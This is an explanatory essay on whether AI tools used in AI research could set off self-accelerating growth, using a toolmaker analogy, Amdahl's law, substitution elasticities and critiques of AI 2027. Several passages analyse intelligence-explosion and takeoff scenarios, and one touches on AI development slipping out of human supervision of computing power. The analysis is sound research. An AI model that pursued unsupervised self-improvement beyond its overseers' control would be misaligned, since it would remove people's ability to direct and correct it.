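# Can tools that help people do research and development set off runaway growth?

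## The question, and the three ways a feedback loop can grow

Research and development (R&D) is the work of finding new knowledge and turning it into products and methods. People do this work with tools, and they use some of those tools to make better ones. Machinists build machine tools with older machine tools, and chip designers lay out new processors on computers that run on earlier processors. Economists and computer scientists have asked whether such a feedback loop could speed itself up, with each round of improvement arriving sooner than the one before, until growth runs away.

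The question matters more in practice now that AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. In *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report on a July 2025 workshop where AI researchers, forecasters and policy experts discussed this practice. They write that some observers see it as the early stages of a self-improvement loop, while others consider it about as dramatic as the move from paper to spreadsheets. Most workshop participants expected AI's role in AI research to keep growing, but they disagreed about whether progress would then accelerate or level off.

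### A toolmaker and her lathe

Suppose a toolmaker works alone and builds lathes, machines that cut metal to shape. A more precise lathe lets her cut more precise parts, so she can build the next lathe sooner, and that one helps her build the lathe after it. Her work is a *feedback loop*, a process whose output later becomes one of its inputs.

Most real loops are longer. In a 2008 post that opens *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson described a cycle in which one type of tool helps improve another, which helps improve a third, and so on until the last helps improve the first. He wrote that such cycles contribute to growth, and that a set of tools can improve together especially quickly when the cycle is short and each tool greatly helps the next. He added that these bursts usually run out soon, and that by his count no more than three in human history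 substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

*Takeoff*, or self-sustaining acceleration, is growth whose rate rises without added people, money or hardware from outside the loop, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. If the toolmaker hires two apprentices every year, her workshop may well speed up, but the reason could be the apprentices rather than the lathes.

A feedback loop does not always lead to runaway growth. Suppose a machinist uses each lathe to build a better one. Each new lathe lets her work 5% faster, but the next improvement of the same size takes 10% more work because she has already made the easy ones. Each lathe then takes about 5% longer to build than the one before (1.10 divided by 1.05), so her progress slows even though each new lathe helps her. If each lathe instead let her work 10% faster and the next improvement took only 5% more work,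 each lathe would take less time to build than the one before.

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), a research note on this question, gives a similar example that includes reinvestment. A system holds 200 units of input, produces 20 units of output, and reinvests a tenth of that output. This adds 2 units to the original 200, so the system grows by 1%. Later the system holds 400 units. If it now produces 40, it adds 4, and growth is still 1%. If it produces 80, it adds 8, and growth rises to 2%. If it produces only 30, it adds 3, and growth falls to 0.75%, even though the system produces more than before and reinvests the same share.

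Some feedback loops do accelerate. Forethought's historical example is the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, but only 40 years, from 1960 to 2000, to double from 3.2 billion. More people meant more farmers, and also more people to think of better ways to farm. Ten more lathes, by contrast, would not give a workshop ten more toolmakers to think of improvements.

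### Tools that help, and machines that do the whole job

The lathe is an example of *augmentation*, in which a tool does or speeds up part of a job and people still do the rest. The toolmaker decides what to build, measures the result and works out why a spindle wobbles. *Full automation* means machines can do every task in the job, so output no longer depends on the number of people. In a fully automated workshop, machines would design, build and test their own successors, and each new machine would add to the workshop's capacity for research.

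The best-known argument for runaway improvement is about full automation. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

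Good's premise does not fit a tool that drafts code for a programmer or cuts parts for a toolmaker, because such a tool surpasses people at some activities and leaves the others to them. Good recognized this difference. In a passage included in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, he remarks that machines have the advantage in speed and accuracy at routine calculation, and people in imagination. Extending his conclusion to augmentation requires a further argument showing how the loop can run away while people remain part of it.

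The word "unquestionably" is too strong even for the machine Good had in mind. A machine that can design a better machine creates a feedback loop, but the next design won't necessarily come sooner or be a bigger step. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make this objection with a series of economic models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In their models, even full automation may not cause an explosion if new ideas become harder to find or the loop runs short of an essential input.

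Much of the public argument mixes these things up. *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a companion note by two of the paper's authors at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, traces part of the confusion to the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Some writers use it whenever better AI helps to make AI. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI development with no people involved. Recursive self-improvement has been going on for years by the loosest definition and has not begun by the strictest. The note drops the phrase as a technical term and focuses on how strong the feedback is.

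### Feedback strength

We can measure that strength as an *elasticity*, the economic term for the percentage change in an output that follows a one percent change in an input. If 1% more fertilizer gives 0.3% more wheat, the elasticity of wheat with respect to fertilizer is 0.3.

Let A be the quality of the toolmaker's lathes, with today's lathe at 1, and let g be her growth rate today. Then write

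rate of improvement = g × A^k

The exponent k, or *feedback strength*, is the percentage by which the pace of improvement rises when the technology gets one percent better and everything from outside the loop is held fixed. If k is 0.5, a lathe four times as good doubles the pace. If k is 1, the pace quadruples, and if k is 1.5, it rises eightfold.

If k is above zero, better lathes increase the amount of quality the toolmaker adds each year. But each doubling also requires more added quality than the last, so whether doublings speed up depends on the percentage growth rate. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives that rate as g × A^(k − 1), which rises with A only if k is above 1. If k is between 0 and 1, she adds more each year, but her percentage growth rate falls.

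Several effects determine k. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes two opposing ones: more capable AI does more of the research, but the research gets harder as the easier gains are used up. To combine such effects, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each chain of effects that leads back to the pace of improvement, then add the results across chains. If a 1% better lathe lets the toolmaker work 0.8% faster, but leaves a design that is 0.3% slower to improve, her k is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5.

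Now start three workshops at the same growth rate, 10% a year, compounding continuously, and give each a different k.

| k | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Growth rate after three doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years | 3.5% a year |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 10% a year |
| 1.5 | 5.9 years | 4.1 years | 2.9 years | 28% a year |

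Each doubling takes 2^(1 − k) times as long as the one before it. For k = 0.5 that factor is about 1.41, and for k = 1.5 it is about 0.71.

The workshops are hard to tell apart after five years, when their lathes are 56%, 65% and 78% better than at the start. Imprecise measurement could easily hide those differences. By year 19, the lathes are just under four times as good as at the start in the workshop with k = 0.5, and 400 times as good in the one with k = 1.5. A short record of progress is therefore weak evidence about k, even when the record is accurate.

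With k = 0.5, growth is *sub-exponential*, meaning that it continues but its percentage rate falls, so each doubling takes longer than the last. The lathes are nine times as good after 40 years and 36 times as good after a century. The equation contains no ceiling, so a loop can fall well short of takeoff and still keep growing. Some sceptics do envisage a ceiling. The discussion of *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes an imagined series of AI models with IQs of 180, 190 and 195, each generation designing the next, that approaches 200 but never passes it.

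At k = 1 growth is exactly exponential. Cunningham and colleagues call this case a knife-edge, since any departure from 1, however small, makes growth speed up or slow down. So when an industry improves at a steady rate for decades, a k below 1 combined with a growing supply of people and money is the more likely explanation. Cunningham and colleagues also measure the efficiency of AI algorithms by how little computing power it takes to train a model to a given standard. For the standard of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, the computing power needed fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. But AI companies were also hiring and buying chips rapidly over those years, so we cannot tell from this figure how much of the progress would have happened without the added staff and chips.

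With k = 1.5, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into 20 years (5.9 + 4.1 + 2.9 + ... = 20). In year 20 the equation diverges, meaning that A goes to infinity. No lathe can be infinitely good, so the model must break down by then. It assumes that k stays at 1.5 however good the lathes become, and at some stage the grain of the metal or the physics of cutting will make that assumption false.

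Writers who take takeoff seriously accept that the acceleration would end. Forethought treats accelerating growth as one stretch of an S-shaped curve, which steepens and then flattens as the system nears a physical limit. Tom Davidson, who has modeled AI progress, expected that returns would worsen before growth could become infinite. He gave a roughly 65% chance that AI software progress could accelerate on fixed hardware, and his best guess was that such a run would make the software some hundred to a thousand times better before it slowed. A thousandfold gain in a few years would still be an upheaval, and Cunningham and colleagues, who expect such growth spurts to be temporary, call even a local acceleration notable. A k above 1 means that growth is accelerating now, but how far it will go depends on how long k stays above 1.

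### Why growth might stay sub-exponential

The argument that tools for human researchers will not bring about a takeoff rests on three claims. Tools do only part of the work, so the part people still do limits the overall pace of research. Ideas get harder to find, so the same effort yields a smaller percentage improvement each time. Much of the benefit of a better tool goes to users, customers and competitors, who use it for something other than improving the tool.

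The first two considerations lower k in the toolmaker's equation, while the third limits how much money and equipment the loop can generate for its own use. None of them guarantees a k below 1, and the argument fails if their effects are small enough.

A current version comes from the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects. He grants that AI models are becoming central to making AI models, but argues that the feedback loop weakens as it repeats. His reasons are that agents optimize a single measure well but are much worse at balancing many, that extra agents working in parallel add less and less, and that people still decide who gets the computing power. Lambert expects progress to look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. In the toolmaker's equation, linear growth is the case k = 0, where successive doublings take 10, 20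 and 40 years, so growth with k between 0 and 1 lies between linear and exponential. Lambert bases his argument on his experience of how laboratories train models, and he does not estimate how much the loop weakens.

METR's researchers consider similar obstacles, including shortages of data, computing power and experiments, and don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming. They cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. They are least sure of the link from more capable models to faster improvement in algorithms.

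### Speed, level and acceleration

People who say that a tool has "accelerated" their research can mean quite different things. Take the workshop with k = 0.5 again.

Suppose a rival retires and leaves the toolmaker a lathe twice as good as her own. This one-time gain in level moves her 8.3 years ahead on the same flattening curve. Forty years later, her lathes are about 30% better than they would have been without the gift.

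Suppose instead that she finds a way to organize the shop that permanently doubles her pace at every level of quality. This is faster progress, with g rising from 10% to 20%. Her next three doublings take 4.1, 5.9 and 8.3 years instead of 8.3, 11.7 and 16.6. The change would look dramatic in the first few years, but her third doubling takes as long as the first would have taken without the reorganization.

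In self-sustaining acceleration, the lathes alone would keep making the doublings shorter, without a gift or a reorganization. Forethought makes the same distinction for AI research, between the initial speed-up when machines take over the work and any acceleration after that. A laboratory that finds its engineers work twice as fast with AI as without it has measured a speed-up. To find its k, it would also have to measure how much faster they would work with a somewhat better model, and how much harder the next improvement had become.

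## The work a tool leaves to people

The toolmaker needs 100 hours to build a lathe. She spends 80 of them cutting metal and the other 20 measuring, deciding what to change and working out why the last design fell short. A better lathe shortens only the cutting, so however good her lathes become, the next one will take her at least 20 hours.

Her *assisted share*, s, is the fraction of the work that the tool speeds up, measured by the time the work took before she had the tool. Here s is 80%. Let A again be the quality of her lathe, with today's at 1, and assume that a lathe with A = 4 cuts four times as fast. The cutting then takes s/A of the original total and everything else still takes 1 − s, which gives

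overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/A)

Amdahl's law comes from the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that can be divided among them. The software engineer Fred Brooks later applied similar reasoning to programming tools.

A lathe four times as fast reduces the 80 hours of cutting to 20, so the whole job takes 40 hours and the toolmaker gets 2.5 times as much done. With a lathe sixteen times as fast, the cutting takes 5 hours, the job takes 25, and she gets 4 times as much done. If cutting took no time at all, the job would take 20 hours and she would get 5 times as much done. This limit, 1/(1 − s), depends only on 1 − s, the share of the original job that the lathe does not speed up.

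### How a better tool comes to matter less

The *tool elasticity*, e, is the percentage rise in effective research effort that follows a one percent improvement in the tools. Under Amdahl's law it is

e = (s/A) / ((1 − s) + s/A)

which is the share of her present working time that the toolmaker still spends cutting. At the start she cuts for 80 hours out of 100, so e is 0.8. With the lathe four times as fast she cuts for 20 hours out of 40, and e is 0.5. With the lathe sixteen times as fast she cuts for 5 hours out of 25, and e is 0.2. Cutting is the only thing a better lathe can shorten, and she does less and less of it.

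A fall in e changes the feedback strength k, which was 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 in the earlier example. The 0.3 stood for the greater difficulty of the next improvement. If it stays the same while e falls, k drops to 0.2 once the lathe is four times as good and to −0.1 once it is sixteen times as good. A negative k means she adds less quality per year than she did with a worse lathe. So the example of a workshop that kept k at 0.5 for a century was optimistic, unless something keeps e from falling.

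Growth could be sustained if the tool takes over new kinds of work, so that the share of work it assists rises over time, or if the toolmaker changes how she works.

### When cheap work can stand in for scarce work

Amdahl's law assumes that making each lathe still takes the same amount of cutting and the same amount of thought. A toolmaker with a very fast lathe would change that mix. Instead of spending an hour calculating the right cut for a spindle, she could cut six slightly different spindles and keep the most accurate. Programmers do something similar when they ask an AI model for several drafts of a function and run the tests on all of them. People substitute work that has become faster for work that hasn't, so their gains can exceed the figure Amdahl's law gives.

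Economists measure the size of such a shift by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma). If a unit of cutting takes 1% less time relative to a unit of thinking, the toolmaker does σ% more cutting per unit of thinking. At σ = 0 the ratio of cutting to thinking never changes, as in Amdahl's law. At σ = 1, the Cobb-Douglas case, she does twice as much cutting per unit of thinking when cutting takes half as long, so her time stays split 80 to 20. Her tool elasticity therefore stays at 0.8 however good the lathe becomes, and the overall speed-up is A^s.

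For other values of σ, if she divides her hours as well as she can, the speed-up is

(s × A^(σ − 1) + 1 − s)^(1/(σ − 1))

The table applies this to an assisted share of 80%.

| σ | Speed-up with a tool 4 times as fast | 16 times as fast | Infinitely fast | e at A = 1, 4 and 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl) | 2.5 | 4 | 5 | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 6.3 | 25 | 0.8, 0.67, 0.5 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.0 | 9.2 | no limit | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 |
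| 2 | 3.4 | 13 | no limit | 0.8, 0.94, 0.98 |

σ makes little difference when a tool is four times as fast, but matters more than anything else when it is infinitely fast. A laboratory with the fourfold tool could not easily tell from its own output which row it was in. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates that when AI labour is unlimited and people move to the tasks it can't do, the ceiling for AI research is Amdahl's ceiling raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). With a fifth of the work left to people, that is 5 at σ = 0, about 62 at the paper's baseline of 0.61, and nearly 13,000 at the top of its range, 0.83.

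Nobody has measured σ between research tasks. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from an existing model of AI automation, and comparable models use values between 0.5 and 0.67, based on how easily capital and labour replace each other across the whole economy. Those values may be a poor guide to how easily one research task can replace another in a laboratory.

The reply to Amdahl is correct but limited. If σ is below 1, a ceiling remains and e still falls towards zero, only later. Even if σ is above 1, e never exceeds 1 in this set-up. The reply also assumes that a large amount of abundant work can make up for a shortage of scarce work, which is doubtful where quality matters. Tadepalli notes that the standard growth models add all research effort into one total, which implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's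 original GPT models. He finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree. Likewise, cutting six spindles at random helps only if the toolmaker can recognize the accurate one.

### Experiments and computing power

AI research also needs computing power, which a better research tool doesn't supply. A researcher who writes code in minutes with an AI assistant may still wait days for chips to train a trial model, and the laboratory has a limited number of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for R&D in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to the final training runs of the models it released. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that physical steps such as making better chips can't be sped up without limit and will dampen any feedback loop that depends on them.

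How much this matters again depends on substitution. More thought can save computing power, because researchers may learn as much from a small, carefully designed run as from a large, careless one. A footnote in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models research as a Cobb-Douglas mix of cognitive labour with physical labour and equipment. It puts the elasticity for cognitive labour at 0.7, because wages make up around 70% of R&D spending. With the other input fixed, ten times the cognitive labour would give 5 times the research effort, and a thousand times the cognitive labour would give about 126 times. But spending shares reflect the mix of inputs that laboratories use now, so they don't show whether the 0.7 would still hold after a thousandfold increase in one input alone. The footnote also assumes the Cobb-Douglas form without arguing for it.

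*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ between computing power and researchers from the behaviour of AI companies. It uses figures for OpenAI (2016 to 2024), DeepMind (2014 to 2024), Anthropic (2022 to 2024) and DeepSeek (2023 and 2024). Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers over this period. If a company responds to a 1% fall in that relative price by raising its computing power per employee by more than 1%, σ is above 1 and the two are substitutes. If it responds by less than 1%, they are complements, and a shortage of one holds back the other.

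Whitfill and Wu first estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which makes computing power and researchers strong substitutes. They then considered that researchers might need experiments close in size to the best current models, rather than just computing power. Those models grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages even as each calculation became cheaper. With this change, the estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the case of fixed proportions. The same purchases therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether we count computing power or experiments.

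Whitfill and Wu consider a future AI that fully replaces human researchers while the stock of chips stays the same. If σ is above 1, progress could accelerate as long as ideas do not get harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, research effort levels off no matter how many AI researchers the company runs. Progress could then accelerate only if it would already have done so with a fixed team of people and no AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

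The data are too weak to support a firm conclusion. The headcounts include sales and operations staff, and for many company-years the wages come from job postings and salary websites. Most importantly, the amount of computing power used for research is a guess. According to a press report, OpenAI spent a third as much on computing for research as on training in 2024, and Whitfill and Wu applied that ratio to every company in every year. A constant error in the ratio would not bias the results, but a ratio that changed over time would, and they acknowledge that the second version in effect holds the number of frontier experiments constant. The one-third figure also seems inconsistent with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D computing went to experiments, which suggests that people distinguish research from training in very different ways.

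The first result also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculate it another way, the estimate drops from 2.58 to 0.89, which is slightly on the side of complements but too close to 1 to distinguish from it. They describe their results as qualitatively similar across such checks, which overstates the similarity in this case. A year later, in a paper with Cunningham and other colleagues, both call the findings inconclusive.

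Experiments could provide better evidence. One essay on the dispute is titled *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest some. A company could give its teams random amounts of staff and computing power and compare their progress. That would be expensive, so it might instead vary the amount of AI labour, or ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the people, twice the chips, or both.

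### AI 2027 and Amdahl's law

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and improve rapidly. In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman (2025) calls it the best-researched argument for short timelines but criticizes the arithmetic it depends on.

The forecast behind the scenario has a series of milestones, each with an estimate of how much faster AI research would go than it would with people alone:

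- A superhuman coder, which can do any coding task that a company's best engineer does, multiplies the pace by 5.
- A superhuman AI researcher, which can do the job of the best human researcher faster and cheaply enough to run many copies, multiplies it by 25.
- A superintelligent AI researcher, vastly better than the best human, multiplies it by 250.
- Artificial superintelligence, much better than the best human at every cognitive task, multiplies it by 2,000.

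The scenario depends heavily on these multipliers. The forecasters' median estimates are that the last three steps would take 3.4, 19 and 95 years with no help from AI and no growth in computing power. The scenario fits this more than a century of research into a few calendar years.

Under Amdahl's law, a 25-fold speed-up is impossible if more than 4% of the work stays at its old pace. For a 2,000-fold speed-up the limit is 0.05%, or one hour in a working year of 2,000 hours. Newman points out that besides running experiments, people building a model collect and clean data, design evaluations, supervise training runs and try out the result to see whether it feels right. In the discussion below the post, he imagines 200 such activities, each at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is superb at 150 of them, good at 40 and no better than people at the last 10, those 10 make up at least 1% of the work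 and limit the speed-up to 100-fold at most.

The forecasters had anticipated the objection. They asked readers to imagine an AI that chooses experiments brilliantly but is poor at carrying them out. Even if carrying them out takes half of all research time and gets no faster, better choices alone could more than double progress. This is a fair point, because Amdahl's law measures time saved, while an experiment that yields as much information as ten ordinary ones mainly makes each hour more productive. Newman answers that AI research is a collection of many different activities rather than a product of two factors, and that AI will probably learn to choose good experiments well after it learns to carry them out.

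Ryan Greenblatt, who took part in the discussion, gave a more damaging reply. He read each milestone as a claim about the AI's weakest relevant ability. A superhuman AI researcher is by definition at least as good as people at every task that would otherwise hold research up, so there is no slow human work left to limit the overall speedup under Amdahl's law. Another reply was that an AI merely as good as people at the ten stubborn activities, but running 30 times as fast, would finish those activities 30 times as fast too.

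Newman accepted this and, in *Updates from comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, withdrew the claim that the law would limit progress after each milestone. He instead questioned how long it would take to reach the milestones, since people must build the first superhuman researcher without the help of one. He still found the largest multipliers hard to believe, though he allowed that his intuition could be wrong.

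Despite the withdrawal, the argument still applies to augmentation, which by definition leaves some work to people. The superhuman coder, for example, does engineering tasks but leaves people to choose the experiments. It can give a fivefold speed-up only if the work left to people is no more than a fifth of the total, or if fast coding can partly replace good judgement, as extra spindles partly replace calculation. One reply to Newman conceded that the mix of tasks matters at this stage, but doubted that it would change the forecast much.

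Newman also asked for a full list of the activities that go into making a new model, which would help settle the matter. Anthropic has since made one for its own research and development. According to Tadepalli, it contains 378 task categories, weighted by staff time and rated by how far AI has automated each. The company has published only totals, so outsiders still can't see which tasks remain with people or how large they are.

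### Slow companies and fast ones

If AI could do every research task, computing power would be the main remaining limit, and the argument would depend on how much better researchers could do with the same chips. A thought experiment in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* addresses this by comparing three imaginary companies that each have the same total computing power, 10 million H100-years (an H100-year is one Nvidia H100 AI chip running for a year).

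| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | median at a leading AI company | mixed, with some of the best | all at the level of the world's best 100 |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers run 50 times as fast as people, so a calendar year gives them 50 years to think. Most readers will feel that SlowCorp would achieve far less in its week than NormalCorp in its year, even with the same number of chip-hours. The post's guess is that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's entire output in a tenth of its year or less. Going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp multiplies the researchers' time by about the same factor. Unless there is some reason why slowing researchers down would matter much more than speeding them up, that step ought to bring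 a speed-up of at least about 10, and the post's best guess is 20.

The post explains this with the example of a wheat farm. A farm with a hundredth of its usual water grows very little, but one with a hundred times its usual water grows hardly more than before, because it runs out of land. If researchers and computing power have equal weight and σ is 0.5, cutting researchers' time to a fiftieth reduces research to about 4% of its normal level, while multiplying their time by 50 does not even double it. The two effects are equally large only in the Cobb-Douglas case, where each changes research by a factor of about 7. Until somebody measures σ, the intuition about SlowCorp is therefore compatible with almost any view about AutomatedCorp.

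The post answers that today's balance between researchers and chips is not special. The computing power used for AI research grew by more than seven orders of magnitude in the 12 years to 2025, and it would be a coincidence if extra labour stopped helping right now. A commenter objected that the bottleneck is the number of experiments near the frontier, not raw computing power, and that this number did not grow over those years. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates differ on this assumption. Fast researchers could get around the bottleneck by working on smaller models, though by the discussion's estimate this would set them back about four years of algorithmic progress. The commenter agreed that this might work, but asked whether anyone could have invented today's reasoning models by running many experiments on models the size of GPT-2. A small model may be too weak to show whether the idea works.

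The AutomatedCorp thought experiment proves less about tools that assist people than it seems to, because all of AutomatedCorp's workers are fast. If a company's 4,000 employees do 80% of their work 50 times as fast and the rest at the old pace, Amdahl's law gives an overall speed-up of 4.6 times, before counting any limit from a shortage of chips.

### Lambert's lossy loop

Nathan Lambert, who works in AI, reaches a similar position. He had already replied to *AI 2027* in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, and he concedes much more in "Lossy self-improvement", where he writes that AI is automating engineering now and that basic model research will follow. But he denies that the loop then runs without losing efficiency. He says recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop in which each model brings a bigger improvement than the last and no friction builds up, and he thinks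 friction undermines all of this.

One source of friction is that AI can automate too narrow a range of research. An agent can lower a model's error on a test set, but that doesn't always make the model more useful to people. In post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a usable product, Lambert estimates that over 90% of the difficulty is in the last 1 to 3% of performance, where improving one area easily damages another. He remembers excitement during his doctorate, between 2017 and 2022, about software that would design AI models automatically, but such software never changed his job.

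Cunningham and colleagues make this precise with a model in which a system depends on two algorithms, and AI can improve only one of them. The system's total compute is the sum of what the two algorithms use. If they use equal amounts at the start, cutting one to zero only halves the total. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to the product instead of the working day. Growth speeds up briefly, then stalls until AI can improve the other algorithm too.

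Lambert applies Amdahl's law to agents working in parallel. A researcher who moves from writing code by hand to running three or four agents gains a great deal. Some people can find useful work for 30 or 40 agents a day, but few could think of 300 or 400 tasks. The agents are also so similar that they tend to propose the same solutions. If setting a task and checking the result takes 15 minutes of a researcher's time, the researcher can handle at most 32 tasks in an eight-hour day, however many agents are available.

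The obvious reply is that the tasks can get bigger. Fifteen minutes of instruction might once have been enough for an hour of an agent's work and may later be enough for a week of it. This is already happening to some extent. In the METR measurements that Tadepalli uses, the length of software task that leading models complete half the time has doubled every four to seven months. But checking a week of work may take more than 15 minutes, and Lambert would probably say that it does.

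The remaining friction is people's control over computing power, which Lambert does not consider substantial. It matters mainly to people who worry about a takeoff with nobody in charge. The improvements that AI currently makes on its own are local and use less than $1 million worth of resources a day. Lambert thinks a company is unlikely to hand over billions of dollars' worth of computing power without supervision.

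Lambert's forecast of roughly linear progress, or a k of about zero, isn't extreme. With an assisted share of 80%, the toolmaker's k passes through zero when her lathe is about nine times as fast as her first. Lambert accepts that research will speed up, but he describes the gains from automated engineering as fixed improvements in the rate and scale of experiments. In the toolmaker's equation, such improvements raise g without changing k.

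One part of his case, the "complexity brake", would hold even if people had no work left to do. The idea, borrowed from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, is that the more science understands about intelligence, the harder the next advance becomes.

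## Why each improvement is harder than the last

The complexity brake also applies to lathes. The toolmaker may spend a month stiffening the frame to get her first gain, then need a new alloy and a year of trials to get another gain of the same size. To work out how much this slows a feedback loop, economists usually start from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995.

### The return to research

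Let A again be the quality of the technology, and let R be the research effort that goes into it, such as the number of researchers at work. Leaving out a constant, Jones's equation is

rate of improvement = R^λ × A^(1 − β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra people help at any one time. With λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a year. With λ = 0.5, doubling progress takes four times as many researchers, because people duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvement gets harder. With β = 0, a fixed team improves the technology by the same percentage every year. With β = 1, the team adds the same amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

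The *return to research*, r = λ/β, is the number of times the technology's quality doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done on it so far, doubles once. When λ = 1, the total research needed to reach quality A is proportional to A^β, so doubling that total multiplies A by 2^(1/β), which is 1/β, or r, doublings. The same relation holds for other values of λ if research effort grows at a steady rate.

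In the earlier example, making the lathe 1% better made its design 0.3% slower to improve. So 1 − β is −0.3, which means β is 1.3 and, with λ = 1, r is 0.77. Each doubling takes the toolmaker about 2.5 times as much research as the one before.

### The condition for acceleration

Tools enter the equation through R. Keep the number of people fixed at H, and let better technology raise their effective research effort to H × A^e, where e is the tool elasticity. Jones's equation becomes

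rate of improvement = (H × A^e)^λ × A^(1 − β) = H^λ × A^(1 − β + eλ)

This is the toolmaker's equation again, with feedback strength k = 1 − β + eλ. Growth accelerates only if k is above 1, so eλ must be greater than β. Dividing both sides by β gives the condition

e × r > 1

The toolmaker's e of 0.8 and r of 0.77 multiply to 0.62, so her growth slows down.

If r is 2, acceleration requires an e above 0.5. If r is 1, even full automation, with e = 1, gives only steady exponential growth. If r is 0.5, acceleration requires an e above 2. The loop can't reach that by itself if doubling the technology's quality at most doubles research effort, though feedback from other fields could help.

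A toolmaker who meets the condition at first can later stop meeting it, because e falls as the tool takes up less of the working day. Suppose her r were 2. At the start e × r would be 1.6, and her progress would accelerate. But under Amdahl's law, her e would fall to 0.5 by the time her lathe was four times as good. That would bring e × r down to 1, so the acceleration would end after two doublings of the lathe's quality.

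Forethought illustrates the same race under full automation with an example in which AI systems running on a fixed stock of chips write research papers. At first, one system writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two systems. If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the second and third take only 3 and 4.5 papers, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after 8 months if the pattern continues. Improvement gets harder in both versions. The return to research is 0.63 when the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, and 1.7 when it rises by half.

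A loop that slows down can still be fast for a while. In another of Forethought's examples, r is 0.7 and AI software doubles in the first month after full automation. Each doubling then takes 35% longer than the last, but the software still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb compared the rate of technological progress with the research effort behind it in several industries. They estimated effort by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. Their best-known case is the computer chip. By their count, keeping up the usual doubling of chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

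Bloom and colleagues also studied the whole US economy, using total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) reanalyse these data in *Estimating Idea Production*. Productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. When both grow steadily, r is the first rate divided by the second, which here is about 0.27. Bloom and colleagues' method gives 0.32. With r at 0.32, each doubling of productivity takes almost nine times as much research as the last, and e would have to exceed 3 for growth to accelerate.

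The chip figures give a different result, an r of around 5. Research effort rose 18-fold over roughly four decades, doubling about every ten years, while chip density doubled about every two years. Forethought cites similar estimates by Tom Davidson, of about 7 for computing hardware over the long run and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022, and warns that they may be somewhat too high. So r stayed far above 1 even though ideas about chips became much harder to find. Bloom and colleagues' finding that ideas are getting harder to find means only that β is above zero. That is compatible with an e × r above 1, so the finding doesn't rule out takeoff, although it is often taken as evidence against it.

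The estimate of 5 for r counts researchers but leaves out their improving tools, so it doesn't show that chips were close to takeoff either. Suppose the true r is 2 and e is 0.3, so that e × r is 0.6 and the loop can't accelerate. While the number of researchers doubles once, chip density doubles five times, and the better chips add another 1.5 doublings of research effort. Total effort therefore doubles 2.5 times, which at an r of 2 gives the five doublings of density. Someone who counted only the researchers would get an r of 5 and an e × r of 1.5, and would wrongly conclude that an e of 0.3 was more than enough for takeoff.

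Choosing what to count is a general difficulty in this kind of research. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because they couldn't say which research to count, since electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed. Critics have also objected to how they measured research effort in the cases they did include, especially chips.

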